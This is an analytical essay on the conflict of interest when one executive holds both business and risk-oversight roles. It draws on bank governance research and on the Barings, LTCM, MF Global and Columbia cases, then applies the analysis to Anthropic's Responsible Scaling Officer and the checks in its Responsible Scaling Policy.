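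A CRO may withhold information too. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion. The more the two disagree, the harder the adviser works to find information, and the less of it the adviser reveals. A board that appoints a lifelong sceptic as CRO may therefore get more thorough research but hear less of what the CRO finds.

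Beniers and colleagues show that when two advocates search at the same time and one finds something early, the other may give up unless the board pays more. They suggest searching in turn, as when a government ministry first argues for a bigger budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Firms with separate risk staff often do this already, with the business making a proposal and the risk staff reviewing it. However, decisions take longer this way.

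### Judgement bends without intent

Even an executive who ignores financial incentives and looks for evidence on both sides may misjudge that evidence. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*.

The first study involved 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of them to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. Years of experience made no difference.

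These auditors had reasons to be careful. They had all come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the title of their consent form mentioned independence and bias. They also had only one role, so giving the review to a separate person does not remove that person's tendency to favour whoever hired them.

The second experiment is closer to a combined role. The researchers put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each side. Each group negotiated the sale of a company, E-Settle, which eight professors had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the professors' figure, so they had a reason to be accurate.

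Although all the advisers had read the same information, the sellers' advisers gave an average private estimate of $17.6 million, while the buyers' advisers gave $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $130,000 on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. The sellers' advisers also underestimated their bias. Impartial volunteers might also have disagreed with the professors, but the gap between the two groups of advisers doesn't depend on the professors being right.

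Advisers on a flat fee of $9 were not clearly less biased than those who shared in their client's gains or hoped for more business from the client. This suggests that a bank could stop paying its CFO–CRO a profit bonus and still get biased risk decisions. But the study doesn't show that money is unimportant, because it had only 56 advisers, split among six combinations of role and pay, and they stood to gain a few dollars each. An executive with $90 million at stake might behave differently.

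In the third experiment, every adviser got a flat fee, and some never met their clients. The sellers' advisers still gave higher private estimates than the buyers' advisers, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. The researchers also paid the buyers and sellers themselves to give accurate private estimates. Sellers averaged $18.4 million and buyers $11.0 million. These buyers and sellers were the most like a dual-hatted executive, because they had their own money in the deal and then tried to judge it impartially. The advisers were also overconfident, since 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

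Moore and colleagues think people who have argued for one side recall those arguments more easily when they later try to be neutral. A chief science officer who has spent a year explaining why a model is worth building would have many such arguments ready. The effect could be larger for executives than for the volunteers, who had held their roles only briefly, although executives also have more practice at weighing evidence.

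*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes "moral seduction", a process in which professionals often fail to see how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Threatening to punish people for their bias will do little good if they don't notice it.

In practice, a second review by the same person adds very little. Suppose a new AI model has 20 serious flaws and the first review catches 70% of them, leaving six. An independent reviewer who catches half of those leaves three. If the first reviewer looks again and catches only 10% of what they missed, 5.4 remain on average. The independent reviewer is more useful, even though they catch a smaller share of the flaws in front of them than the first reviewer did initially.

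A firm can separate the roles and still have its expert do the first review. An expert who held both roles could make up for the lack of an independent reviewer by catching more flaws the first time, but they would have to catch about 83% to leave only three after checking their own work again. If an independent reviewer followed that same first review and caught half of the remaining flaws, fewer than two would be left.

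The independent reviewer's 50% isn't guaranteed either. A reviewer who reruns the same tests, or asks the first reviewer where to look, will tend to miss the same flaws and may do no better than 10%.

### When a separate risk officer fails

Many of the banks that lost heavily in the 2008 financial crisis had separate risk managers. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, in *Financial Risk Management* (2009), built a model to explain when such managers fail. A trader chooses between a safer and a riskier investment, and a risk manager can reject the choice. The trader gets a bonus if the investment succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so they are biased towards the riskier one. The risk manager helps because a trader who expects a rejection has less reason to propose a bad investment.

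Suppose the available information gives the safer investment a 70% chance of success and the riskier one 30%. The safer one would earn the trader a bonus of $100,000 if it succeeded. With no risk manager, the trader would choose the riskier one if its bonus were above about $233,000. If a risk manager approves the safer investment 70% of the time and the riskier one 30% of the time, the trader can expect $49,000 from the safer investment, and would choose the riskier one only if its bonus were above about $544,000.

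The risk manager does some good, but a large enough bonus can still tempt the trader. Risk managers are also less effective when they have poor information. If the chances were 60% and 40%, and the risk manager approved the investments in those proportions, a bonus of $225,000 would be enough to tempt the trader. Riskier investments add to the temptation because they offer the trader more if they succeed.

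The risk manager's own pay also matters. If a share in the profits made the risk manager twice as willing to approve the riskier investment, the bonus needed to tempt the trader would fall from about $544,000 to about $272,000. That is only about $39,000 more than with no risk manager, so the firm would lose nearly nine-tenths of the protection even though a separate person still held the risk post. A CFO–CRO with a profit bonus has the same weakness and also makes some of the proposals.

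A trader can also secure a risk manager's cooperation by offering something in return, such as help getting a better-paid job in trading. Landier and colleagues mention the French bank Société Générale, which lost $7.7 billion in 2008 through unauthorised bets by the trader Jérôme Kerviel. The bank's internal inquiry referred to collusion by an employee in the department that processed his trades. Goldman Sachs moved staff between trading and risk management to spread knowledge, but this practice could tempt risk managers to cooperate with traders they hope will hire them.

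One remedy in the model is to charge more for funding an investment when the evidence is against it, which gives the risk manager a stronger reason to refuse. Before the crisis, the Swiss bank UBS instead passed its cheap funding on to its traders without adjusting the price for how they used it. But the remedy depends on good information, and it becomes less effective when markets underestimate the risk.

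Risk managers can also come to believe what the traders believe. At UBS, according to Landier and colleagues, risk managers' pay and careers did not depend on the profits of the traders who bought mortgage investments. Yet UBS's own report on its losses found that the bank's view of the subprime market seemed to rest mostly on the business side's analysis. The report found no sign that the risk staff had looked for other opinions. The traders' unit lost about $12 billion in 2007.

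Landier and colleagues suggest that a risk manager who can't change what a trader buys may find it more pleasant to believe the investment will do well. The trader, expecting an optimistic risk manager, then has even less reason to choose the safer investment. In their model, a risk manager stays realistic when the trader follows the evidence. A separate CRO who can only comment on decisions after the treasury has made them may therefore become optimistic too.

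These failures are a reason to distrust separation that exists only on paper, but they aren't an argument for combining the posts. Combining them leaves the big bonuses and poor information in place and removes the one person who might have refused.

Competition can undermine either arrangement. Bouvard and Lee (2016), in *Risk Management Failures*, modelled financial firms that race each other to trading opportunities. Careful risk management takes time, so when one firm abandons it, the others face more pressure to do the same. Each firm's decision can be rational even though the firms would collectively do better if they all kept the checks. Even if a board appoints an independent CRO with a secure job and a flat salary, the firm may still drop the CRO's reviews to keep up with a faster rival.

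## How combined roles have worked in banks, funds and spaceflight

Apparently no study compares banks whose CFO is also the CRO with banks that keep the two posts apart. Researchers have instead measured how strong a bank's risk department is and whom its CRO reports to, and some count a combined post as an ordinary CRO. Official inquiries describe the best-known failures of combined roles in much more detail, but they cover only organisations where something had already gone badly wrong.

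### Strong risk departments

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the country's bank assets in 2007. They scored each company for every year from 1994 to 2009 on six measures. Four were about the chief risk officer (CRO): whether the bank had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average.

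They then looked at tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the distance from an average bank to one in the top sixth) had tail risk of about 4.1% to 4.4% the next year, depending on the method. It was also more profitable.

The scores from just before the 2008 crisis fit this pattern only loosely. The average was about 0.67. Wells Fargo had the highest score, 1.27, and JPMorgan Chase had 1.18. Citigroup, which needed a government rescue, had 0.48. Corus Bankshares had the lowest, 0.14, and failed in 2009. But Wachovia scored an above-average 0.83 and still had to sell itself to Wells Fargo.

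It is hard to know whether strong risk departments caused any of this. A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also hire a powerful CRO, without the CRO making much difference. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation in how banks responded to the 1998 Russian financial crisis. The banks whose shares fell most that year did not strengthen their risk departments more than other banks did, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change.

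To account for lasting differences in attitude, they compared each bank with itself over time, and the link remained. But a bank's attitude can also change, leading it to promote its CRO and sell risky assets in the same year. To separate the effects of these two changes, they used the rise in scores at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000 to predict each bank's own later score. Banks with higher predicted scores still had lower tail risk, though the statistical evidence was weaker. This helps, but banks of similar size may also have changed their businesses in similar ways.

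Two further results make the obvious explanation less convincing. High-scoring banks seemed to own fewer of the risky mortgage securities central to the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after a fuller adjustment for bank size. When the researchers tested the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the board's committee separately, neither predicted tail risk in comparisons of the same bank over time. The combined score may reflect how seriously a bank takes risk, but a board can't tell from it which part to copy.

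*The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a review of the research, reports limited evidence on what makes a risk department strong. That evidence points to the bank's overall governance. If that is right, a combined post may sometimes result from weak governance. A board that pays little attention to risk might give the CFO the CRO's job to save money, and separating the posts would not make that board pay more attention.

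*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) found no causal effect from the Dodd-Frank Act's requirement that banks have a CRO. This result can be reconciled with Ellul and Yerramilli's because the 2019 study tested whether having a CRO at all made a difference, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured the CRO's standing. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from company filings whether a CRO had the right experience or reported to the risk committee. One of their two methods gave weak evidence that appointing a CRO raised risk. The other covered only banks with $20 billion to $80 billion in assets, so it provides little evidence about the very largest banks.

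### Whom the CRO reports to

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) covers 372 American banks, using data from 2006 and share prices from July 2007 to December 2008. About one in eight of the banks had a chief risk officer (CRO) on its executive board, and the shares of those banks did no better than the others'.

For 85 mostly larger banks, they also recorded whether the CRO reported to the board or to the chief executive. Shareholders in these banks lost an average of 26% over the 18 months. After adjusting for other differences, returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose CRO reported to the board, and about 28 points lower at banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive. The difference between the two arrangements is about $52 on a $100 investment.

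These estimates rest on 13 banks, seven with a CRO who reported to the board and six with one who reported to the chief executive. In a group of six, one bank losing 95% instead of 35% would lower the average return by ten percentage points. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid way to rule out some unmeasured difference between the banks. The results held in many variations of the analysis, but nearly all of those variations used the same 13 banks.

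The comparison group also makes the study hard to use as evidence against combined posts. It consisted of 72 banks whose risk head reported to someone other than the chief executive, or that had no CRO. According to Aebi and colleagues, most banks before the crisis had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the CFO. The comparison group therefore probably included many banks where the CFO was in charge of risk, and the group did better than the six banks where the CRO reported to the chief executive. Those six may just have been unlucky, so the result isn't good evidence that CFOs supervise risk well, but it doesn't show that they do it badly.

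The study's results for risk committees are more useful to a board. Banks with a committee had lower returns than banks without one, unless the committee met often. On the study's main estimates, each extra meeting a year went with a return almost five percentage points higher, so a committee had to meet about seven times a year before the bank's return exceeded that of a bank without one. Seven is not a reliable target, because frequent meetings may just be a sign that directors take the work seriously. But the results are another reason to doubt that creating a post or a committee does much by itself.

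Share returns are also an imperfect measure of how well a bank manages risk. Aebi and colleagues warn that a strong CRO might reduce profits in ordinary years. Shareholders could reasonably object to that, even if depositors and the taxpayers who might have to rescue the bank would not.

### Combined posts in the data

Some of the people these studies count as CROs also had other roles. Aebi and colleagues accepted the job title "Executive VP – Finance & Risk" as equivalent to CRO, so at least one American bank had an executive responsible for both in 2006, but they do not name the bank. The best-documented example remains David Viniar, who was responsible for both finance and risk at Goldman Sachs that year. Small banks may have many more such executives. American Banker reports that some appoint a CRO who also fills other roles, and quotes someone at one of them as saying "a lot of us wear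 different hats".

Ellul and Yerramilli defined a CRO as someone who works exclusively on risk, but at smaller banks they also counted a chief lending officer who was in charge of risk. This is arguably a more serious conflict than a CFO's, because a chief lending officer normally has loans to make.

Where the researchers found no CRO, they assumed that the CFO was probably in charge of risk and used the CFO's pay to estimate how powerful the risk head was. When they instead gave those banks a zero for that item, the link between high scores and low risk became stronger. The researchers did not check who was in charge of risk at those banks, so the result could mean that CFOs were worse at the job than CROs or that nobody was really doing it.

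*Risk governance and bank risk of public commercial banks of OECD* (Malik, 2024) looks from its description like the missing study, because it covers both CROs and CFOs. It uses data on 120 banks in 28 countries from 2001 to 2020. Malik combined six items into an index: whether the bank had a risk committee, a CRO and a CFO, and whether its directors had doctorates, were aged 66 to 75 or were independent. He then compared the index with the Tier 1 capital ratio, which is a bank's core capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. A higher ratio means the bank can absorb larger losses.

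Banks with a higher index had only slightly more capital. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with a capital ratio about 0.01 percentage points higher, compared with an average ratio of 13.2%. Earlier values of the index did not help predict later capital. Having a CRO, on its own, had no statistically significant link with capital.

The index is also a poor guide to whether CROs help. Malik used a statistical method that weights the six items by how they vary together, and it gave the CRO item a negative weight. A bank that appointed a CRO would therefore score lower on the index, other things being equal, so a positive link between the index and capital can't be evidence that CROs help, let alone that separate CROs do.

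Malik treats CRO and CFO as separate yes-or-no items and doesn't report whether one person ever held both posts. The data came from records of individual directors, so someone could probably check this.

| Study | Banks | Comparison | Main result | How a CFO–CRO would appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 American | Strength of the risk department and tail risk | Tail risk 5% to 13% lower for a typical increase in strength | Probably as a bank without a CRO, with the CFO's pay used instead |
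| Aebi and colleagues | 85 American, for reporting lines | CRO's reporting line and share returns in the crisis | Higher returns if the CRO reported to the board, lower if to the chief executive | As a CRO, in at least one case |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94 American | Having a CRO and the volatility of the bank's shares | No significant causal effect | As a CRO, if the job title contained the word "risk" |
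| Malik | 120 in OECD countries | Six-item index and capital | A tiny positive link | As a bank with both a CRO and a CFO |

The closest research on one person holding two top posts is about chief executives who also chair the board. Gontarek and Belghitar (2021), in *CEO chairman controversy*, found that banks with such a chief executive took more risk after the financial crisis. The link disappeared at banks under closer supervision, so outside supervision may partly make up for the lack of separation inside the bank. Aebi and colleagues, however, found that combining the two posts had no clear effect on returns during the crisis. These findings apply only loosely to a CFO–CRO, who, unlike a chair, does not run the body that is supposed to oversee the chief executive.

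A direct test would compare risk at banks before and after they split or merged the CFO and CRO posts. Even that comparison could mislead, because banks often reorganise after a large loss. Risk might fall after a split because the loss had made managers more cautious, rather than because the posts were separated.

### Barings

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a British merchant bank, until its losses brought down the bank in February 1995. He managed both the traders and the settlement office, which confirms, pays for and records trades. Settlement staff do not set risk limits, so this was not dual-hatting in the full sense. But they are often the first to see that a trader's account of his positions is false, and in Singapore they worked for Leeson, who was trading himself.

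Leeson was making large bets on Japanese markets and hiding the losses in an account numbered 88888, while his managers believed that he was earning safe profits from small price differences between exchanges in Singapore and Japan. The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision, which investigated the collapse, put the hidden losses at £23 million at the end of 1993, £208 million at the end of 1994 and £827 million when the bank failed.

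In the summer of 1994, Barings' internal auditors warned that Leeson could make a trade and then have it recorded however he liked. They recommended that he stop running the settlement office, but nobody made sure that he did. An independent settlement manager who arrived that autumn would have had to ask what account 88888 was for. Barings would still have suffered a serious loss, but most of the £827 million loss came after the end of 1994.

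There were other causes. Head office sent Singapore hundreds of millions of pounds without finding out which clients' trades the money was for. Senior managers did not ask hard enough why a supposedly safe business was making so much profit, and several thought someone else was supervising Leeson. He also forged documents when auditors asked about a missing sum. A new settlement manager, working in a small office among Leeson's staff, might have believed him too.

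Of the four cases, Barings most clearly supports separating the roles. The auditors identified the conflict beforehand, fixing it would have cost little, and Leeson used his combined role to hide the losses.

### Long-Term Capital Management

The partners of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, chose its trades and also decided together how much risk it should take, so the two roles were combined in a group rather than in one executive. The partners had both expertise and a personal stake. They included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics, and many of them had much of their wealth in the fund.

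At the end of 1997 the fund returned about $2.7 billion to its outside investors without cutting its positions to match. That left it with roughly $4.8 billion of capital and $125 billion of assets, most of them bought with borrowed money. Its assets were therefore about 26 times its capital, compared with about 17 times if it had kept the $2.7 billion.

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on some of its debt, and investors everywhere rushed to sell risky assets. The fund's many different trades lost money at the same time, and by late September it had lost more than $4 billion. To prevent a sudden collapse, 14 banks and securities firms put in $3.6 billion in a rescue that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York helped arrange. If the fund had kept the $2.7 billion, it would have had about $3 billion of its own capital left.

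An independent risk officer could have insisted that the fund either keep the money or shrink its positions. But that officer would probably have used the same models as the partners, which made such large simultaneous losses look extremely unlikely. The fund's lenders had separate risk departments but still lent to it. A group of American financial regulators that reviewed the episode in 1999 mainly emphasized the fund's heavy borrowing and lenders that had not demanded enough information or collateral.

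The case for separation is much weaker here than at Barings, because nobody had hidden anything from the partners and they could all see how much the fund had borrowed. A second opinion would have helped only if it came from someone who doubted the models and whom the partners could not outvote.

### MF Global

MF Global, an American broker, had a separate CRO. Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs, became its chief executive in 2010 and personally directed a large investment in the bonds of Italy, Spain and other troubled European countries. The position grew to about $6.3 billion, several times the firm's own capital. Corzine was in effect the firm's most important trader, and the staff who were supposed to control its traders worked for him.

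The CRO, Michael Roseman, warned in 2010 about the size of the position and the cash the firm might need if other firms lost confidence in it. The board heard the arguments and approved higher limits. Roseman left early in 2011. The firm went bankrupt on 31 October 2011, after credit rating agencies downgraded it and trading partners demanded more collateral.

This case is a better example of a risk officer lacking power than of dual-hatting. The risk officer, who was separate from the chief executive, had reviewed the decision, disagreed with it and told the board. The outcome might have been different if the board had refused to raise the limit, or if a rule had barred the chief executive from trading. Directors may have found it hard to side with the risk officer against a chief executive who had once run Goldman Sachs.

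Corzine's judgement of the bonds was not bad, since the governments repaid them, but the firm ran out of cash first. Its traditional business was earning little because interest rates were low, its systems for tracking cash were poor, and accounting rules let it record profits from the European trades at the start. In its last days it also used customers' money to keep operating, which left a shortfall of about $1.6 billion, though customers eventually got their money back. A limit on the bond position might have saved the firm, but keeping customers' money separate was a different job, which many other people had a duty to do.

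### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The damage let in hot gas when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which ran the official inquiry, judged NASA's organisation to be as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

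Managers in the shuttle programme were responsible for its schedule and costs. They could also grant waivers, which allowed a shuttle to fly even though some part of it did not meet a safety requirement. A manager who refused a waiver might delay a flight they were responsible for keeping on schedule. More than 3,000 waivers covered parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and over a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in the previous ten years.

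Two decisions might have gone differently. In October 2002, foam from the same area of the tank had hit part of another shuttle's booster. Managers ordered a study but let flights continue without waiting for the results. Someone with no responsibility for the schedule could have grounded the shuttles until engineers understood the problem.

The other decision came while Columbia was in orbit. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing from military telescopes or satellites, but managers did not pursue their requests. Linda Ham chaired the team managing the flight and was also due to help run preparations for a later flight, which a serious finding about foam could have delayed. The inquiry judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had found the damage early enough.

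The accident had many causes besides combined roles. Engineers had used a computer model outside the range of cases it was designed for. It predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the wing's protective tiles, but they discounted this because they thought the model tended to overestimate damage. They also did not send their requests for pictures through the official channel. Budgets had shrunk for years, while NASA's leaders were pressing to complete a section of the International Space Station by February 2004. Foam had hit shuttles so often without disaster that people had come to think of it as a maintenance problem.

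NASA already had separate safety staff, but they depended on the shuttle programme for much of their money and had little influence during the flight. The inquiry therefore recommended an independent technical authority, which would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver to them. It would also decide what counted as an abnormal event and check independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

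Under this separation, the programme's managers would still have run the flights and managed most of the risks, and would have lost only the power to exempt themselves from requirements. Similarly, a bank could let a CFO–CRO run the risk department while someone else decided whether the treasury could exceed its limits.

### Learning from failures alone

All four cases are famous because they ended badly. A branch where one person ran both trading and settlement for ten years without incident would not prompt an official inquiry, and the combined roles at Naval Reactors would not appear in a collection of disasters.

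Suppose ten of 1,000 trading offices fail, and inquiries find that six of the ten had one person in charge of both trading and settlement. To tell whether combining the jobs mattered, we also need to know how many of the 1,000 offices did so. If 600 did, it made no difference, since 1% of both kinds failed. If only 100 did, 6% of the combined offices failed, compared with about 0.4% of the others, which would be a very strong argument for separating the jobs.

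Inquiries are better at explaining how a failure happened than at showing how common such failures are. One case is enough to prove that a trader who controls the records can hide a loss for more than two years, and a bank doesn't need to know how common this is before it moves the settlement office out of the trader's control. The explanation is less certain when it depends on what a separate risk officer would have decided, as it does for LTCM.

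Investigators also know which warnings turned out to be right. They found Roseman's warnings and the engineers' requests for pictures because they looked for them after a disaster. They had no reason to look for warnings that managers had ignored without consequence, so the right decision can look more obvious in a report than it did at the time.

The same problem affects anyone who judges a combined role by its record so far. An assessor who looked at the shuttle programme in December 2002 would have counted 112 flights and only one loss, Challenger, almost 17 years earlier.

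## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

For about three years, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officers (RSOs) have also held senior technical jobs, with no known disaster. The shuttle programme also had a long run of successful flights before the Columbia disaster, so this record is weak evidence that combining the roles is safe. An assessor can learn more from the RSO's written powers and the few RSO judgements that outsiders have been able to examine.

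### Two holders, both founders

Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The first RSO, Sam McCandlish, was therefore responsible for a promise that could have stopped work he helped to lead as chief technology officer.

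Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. McCandlish has since become chief architect, according to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors. Kaplan apparently still holds the post in December 2026, since Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced a successor. A change would be easy to miss, because the policy doesn't name the RSO and the company could appoint a new one without publishing a new version of the policy.

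The policy also has no rule on who appoints the RSO, who can dismiss them or what other jobs they may hold. It requires only "a designated member of staff". The Basel guidance, by contrast, leaves a CRO's appointment and dismissal to the board or its risk committee.

Around the time of the handover, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short. Among them, one round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it attempt a problem several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six.

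Anthropic's review of its own work gives some reason for both confidence and concern about self-review. Anthropic published faults that few outsiders would have found, but it also concluded that a deadline it had missed was too short. It may have been right, since its reason was that rushing makes tests worse. A separate RSO might have agreed, or might have asked for more testers.

### What the officer decides

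Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July and apparently the latest version, gives the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) six main duties. The RSO and the chief executive also jointly judge the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These reports assess the dangers of Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify those dangers.

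The table compares these powers with the work of a chief science officer. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of Anthropic's research Kaplan personally directs, so the middle column is based on a conventional chief science officer, who helps choose which models to build and how to train them.

| Power of the RSO | Overlap with a chief science officer's job | Who else has a part under the policy |
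|---|---|---|
| Approve relevant development and deployment decisions | Judges models they helped to plan | Nobody named, except through Risk Reports |
| Decide whether a Risk Report is adequate, and what to do next | Judges evidence about their own research | The chief executive, and sometimes the board and the trust |
| Interpret the policy | Decides when their research needs stronger safeguards | Nobody named |
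| Propose changes to the policy | Helps to write the limits on their own research | The chief executive proposes too, and the board approves |
| Ensure that safety work under the policy has enough resources | Research needs the same staff and computing power | Nobody named |
| Receive and deal with reports of breaches | Some reports will concern research teams | At least one executive who does not report to the RSO |
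| Review major contracts | Little, beyond a general interest in revenue | Nobody named |

If Kaplan's job is conventional, the first five rows describe serious overlaps, because he would be reviewing activities whose aims or methods he also sets. An assessor should first check whether the job is conventional. If someone else chose the training methods for a particular model and Kaplan only heard about them in meetings, the overlap for that model would be much smaller. His actual role would also matter under the EU Code, which discourages research heads from doing the monitoring.

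Having two people approve a Risk Report is better than having one. Under the policy, the report goes to both for "final review and approval", which suggests that either could refuse, though the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement. But the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a co-founder like Kaplan, and they probably share many assumptions about which dangers are real. A second approver who had spent a career in nuclear safety, for example, would be more likely to ask a question that neither founder had thought of.

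Other staff support the RSO. An advertisement for Anthropic's *Risk Manager, Responsible Scaling Team* describes staff who look for risks to the company's commitments, run "fire drills" to find blind spots and help the RSO brief executives. Internal specialists draft each Risk Report, and Anthropic asks other employees to look for weak methods and missing evidence. Their criticism goes to the chief executive and the RSO, and later to the board.

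This partly resembles Naval Reactors, where engineers wrote down their dissents before the director decided. The resemblance is closest if employees do criticise the draft, but someone who reports to Kaplan as a researcher may hesitate to tell him as RSO that the safety case for their own team's model is weak. Naval Reactors also differed in that nobody's shares depended on the decision.

### Which checks can stop a decision

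Anthropic has placed several checks on the RSO. Some involve the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board.

| Check | What happens | Can it stop a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the board and the LTBT | They receive the Risk Report, the decisions and the internal criticism after approval | No |
| Approval by the board and the LTBT | Both must approve a report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors | Yes |
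| Board approval of policy changes | The board decides after consulting the LTBT | The board can stop a change, but the LTBT only advises |
| Complaints about the RSO | At least one board member receives them | No, though the board could act on one |
| Access for employees | At least 200 people can read the full Risk Report | No |
| External review | Outside experts read the report and publish their comments | No |
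| Procedural review, about once a year | A third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | No |

After reading a report, the board could presumably use its ordinary authority over executives to stop a release. But it would have to reverse a decision two founders had already made, which is harder than withholding consent at the start.

The approval requirement covers arguments about what Anthropic calls marginal risk. Suppose the company believes a new model has a 2% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, but expects competitors to offer similar models soon. It might argue that holding its model back would lower the world's risk by only 0.1 percentage points. If that argument plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report.

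A veto is sensible here. "Others would do it anyway" is a tempting argument for anyone who wants to release something, and a founder may be the person least likely to notice its appeal. But the trigger is weak because the policy doesn't name anyone to decide whether the argument played a major role, and interpreting the policy is one of the RSO's duties. An RSO who sincerely believed that the model's own risk was only 0.01% would see no need to discuss competitors, and the board and the LTBT would learn of the decision afterwards.

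Since April 2026, the LTBT has also been able to request an external review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing the reviewers. This at least prevents the RSO from picking a friendly reviewer. The trustees can ask questions at regular briefings on the company's training plans, tests and safeguards.

A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals who do the review may not own a stake in the company or be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone there. Anthropic therefore holds these reviewers, who can only comment, to a much stricter standard than the RSO, who helps make the decision and may own a large number of shares.

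External review also tends to come late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the LTBT, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the LTBT consider the report. Until it does, reviewers may find serious flaws in a model that people are already using.

The complaints rule has an easily fixed gap. It requires only one recipient of a complaint about the RSO to be a board member, and it doesn't require that member to be independent of the founders. Dario Amodei sits on the board, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs it. A researcher with a complaint about Kaplan might reasonably prefer to send it to a director the LTBT chose.

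The procedural review is, by design, the weakest check on judgement. A reviewer could confirm that the specialists drafted the report, employees commented on it and both executives signed it, without asking whether the executives were right to sign. The reviewer would still notice if the RSO had skipped inconvenient steps.

### Kaplan's defence of the 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy's central promise. Since 2023, it had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company expects to do in any case from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own.

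The stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Kaplan similarly argued in an interview with *TIME* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping model training while its competitors raced ahead.

That argument may well be correct. Someone with no stake in Anthropic could make it, and some people outside the company have partly accepted it. GovAI said that an honest policy is better than commitments a company won't keep, but noted that the new version still relies on Anthropic to report on itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

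As RSO, Kaplan was responsible for a promise that would have required him, as chief science officer, to stop. He could explain in detail why the old promise had become unworkable, and he probably understood the technical reasons better than any outside officer would have. But he couldn't show that he would have reached the same conclusion if he had no research to protect, because a biased RSO could have given the same interview as an unbiased one.

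There was a serious case against changing the policy. A pause by a leading developer might have persuaded governments to act, or shamed a rival into better safeguards. Dropping a promise when it becomes hard to keep also makes a company's next promise less credible. A separate RSO could have put that case to the board in writing, and the board could still have decided to change the policy. If someone at Anthropic did write such a memo, an assessor would learn more from it than from any interview.

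The new version also added some accountability. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to improve "the transparency and accountability of our decision-making", and the Risk Reports contain far more that outsiders can dispute than a short list of safety levels. Later revisions have both strengthened and weakened this accountability. In April, version 3.2 gave the LTBT its power to request reviews. In July, version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public Risk Report, but it also cut the number of employees entitled to the complete text, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200. Anthropic explained that some of the material is highly sensitive and the company has grown.

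Some promises to delay remain, and they depend heavily on the RSO's judgement. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match it, the company will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. A chief science officer is very well placed to estimate how far behind a rival is, but also knows that an estimate of two months instead of twelve would let their own project continue.

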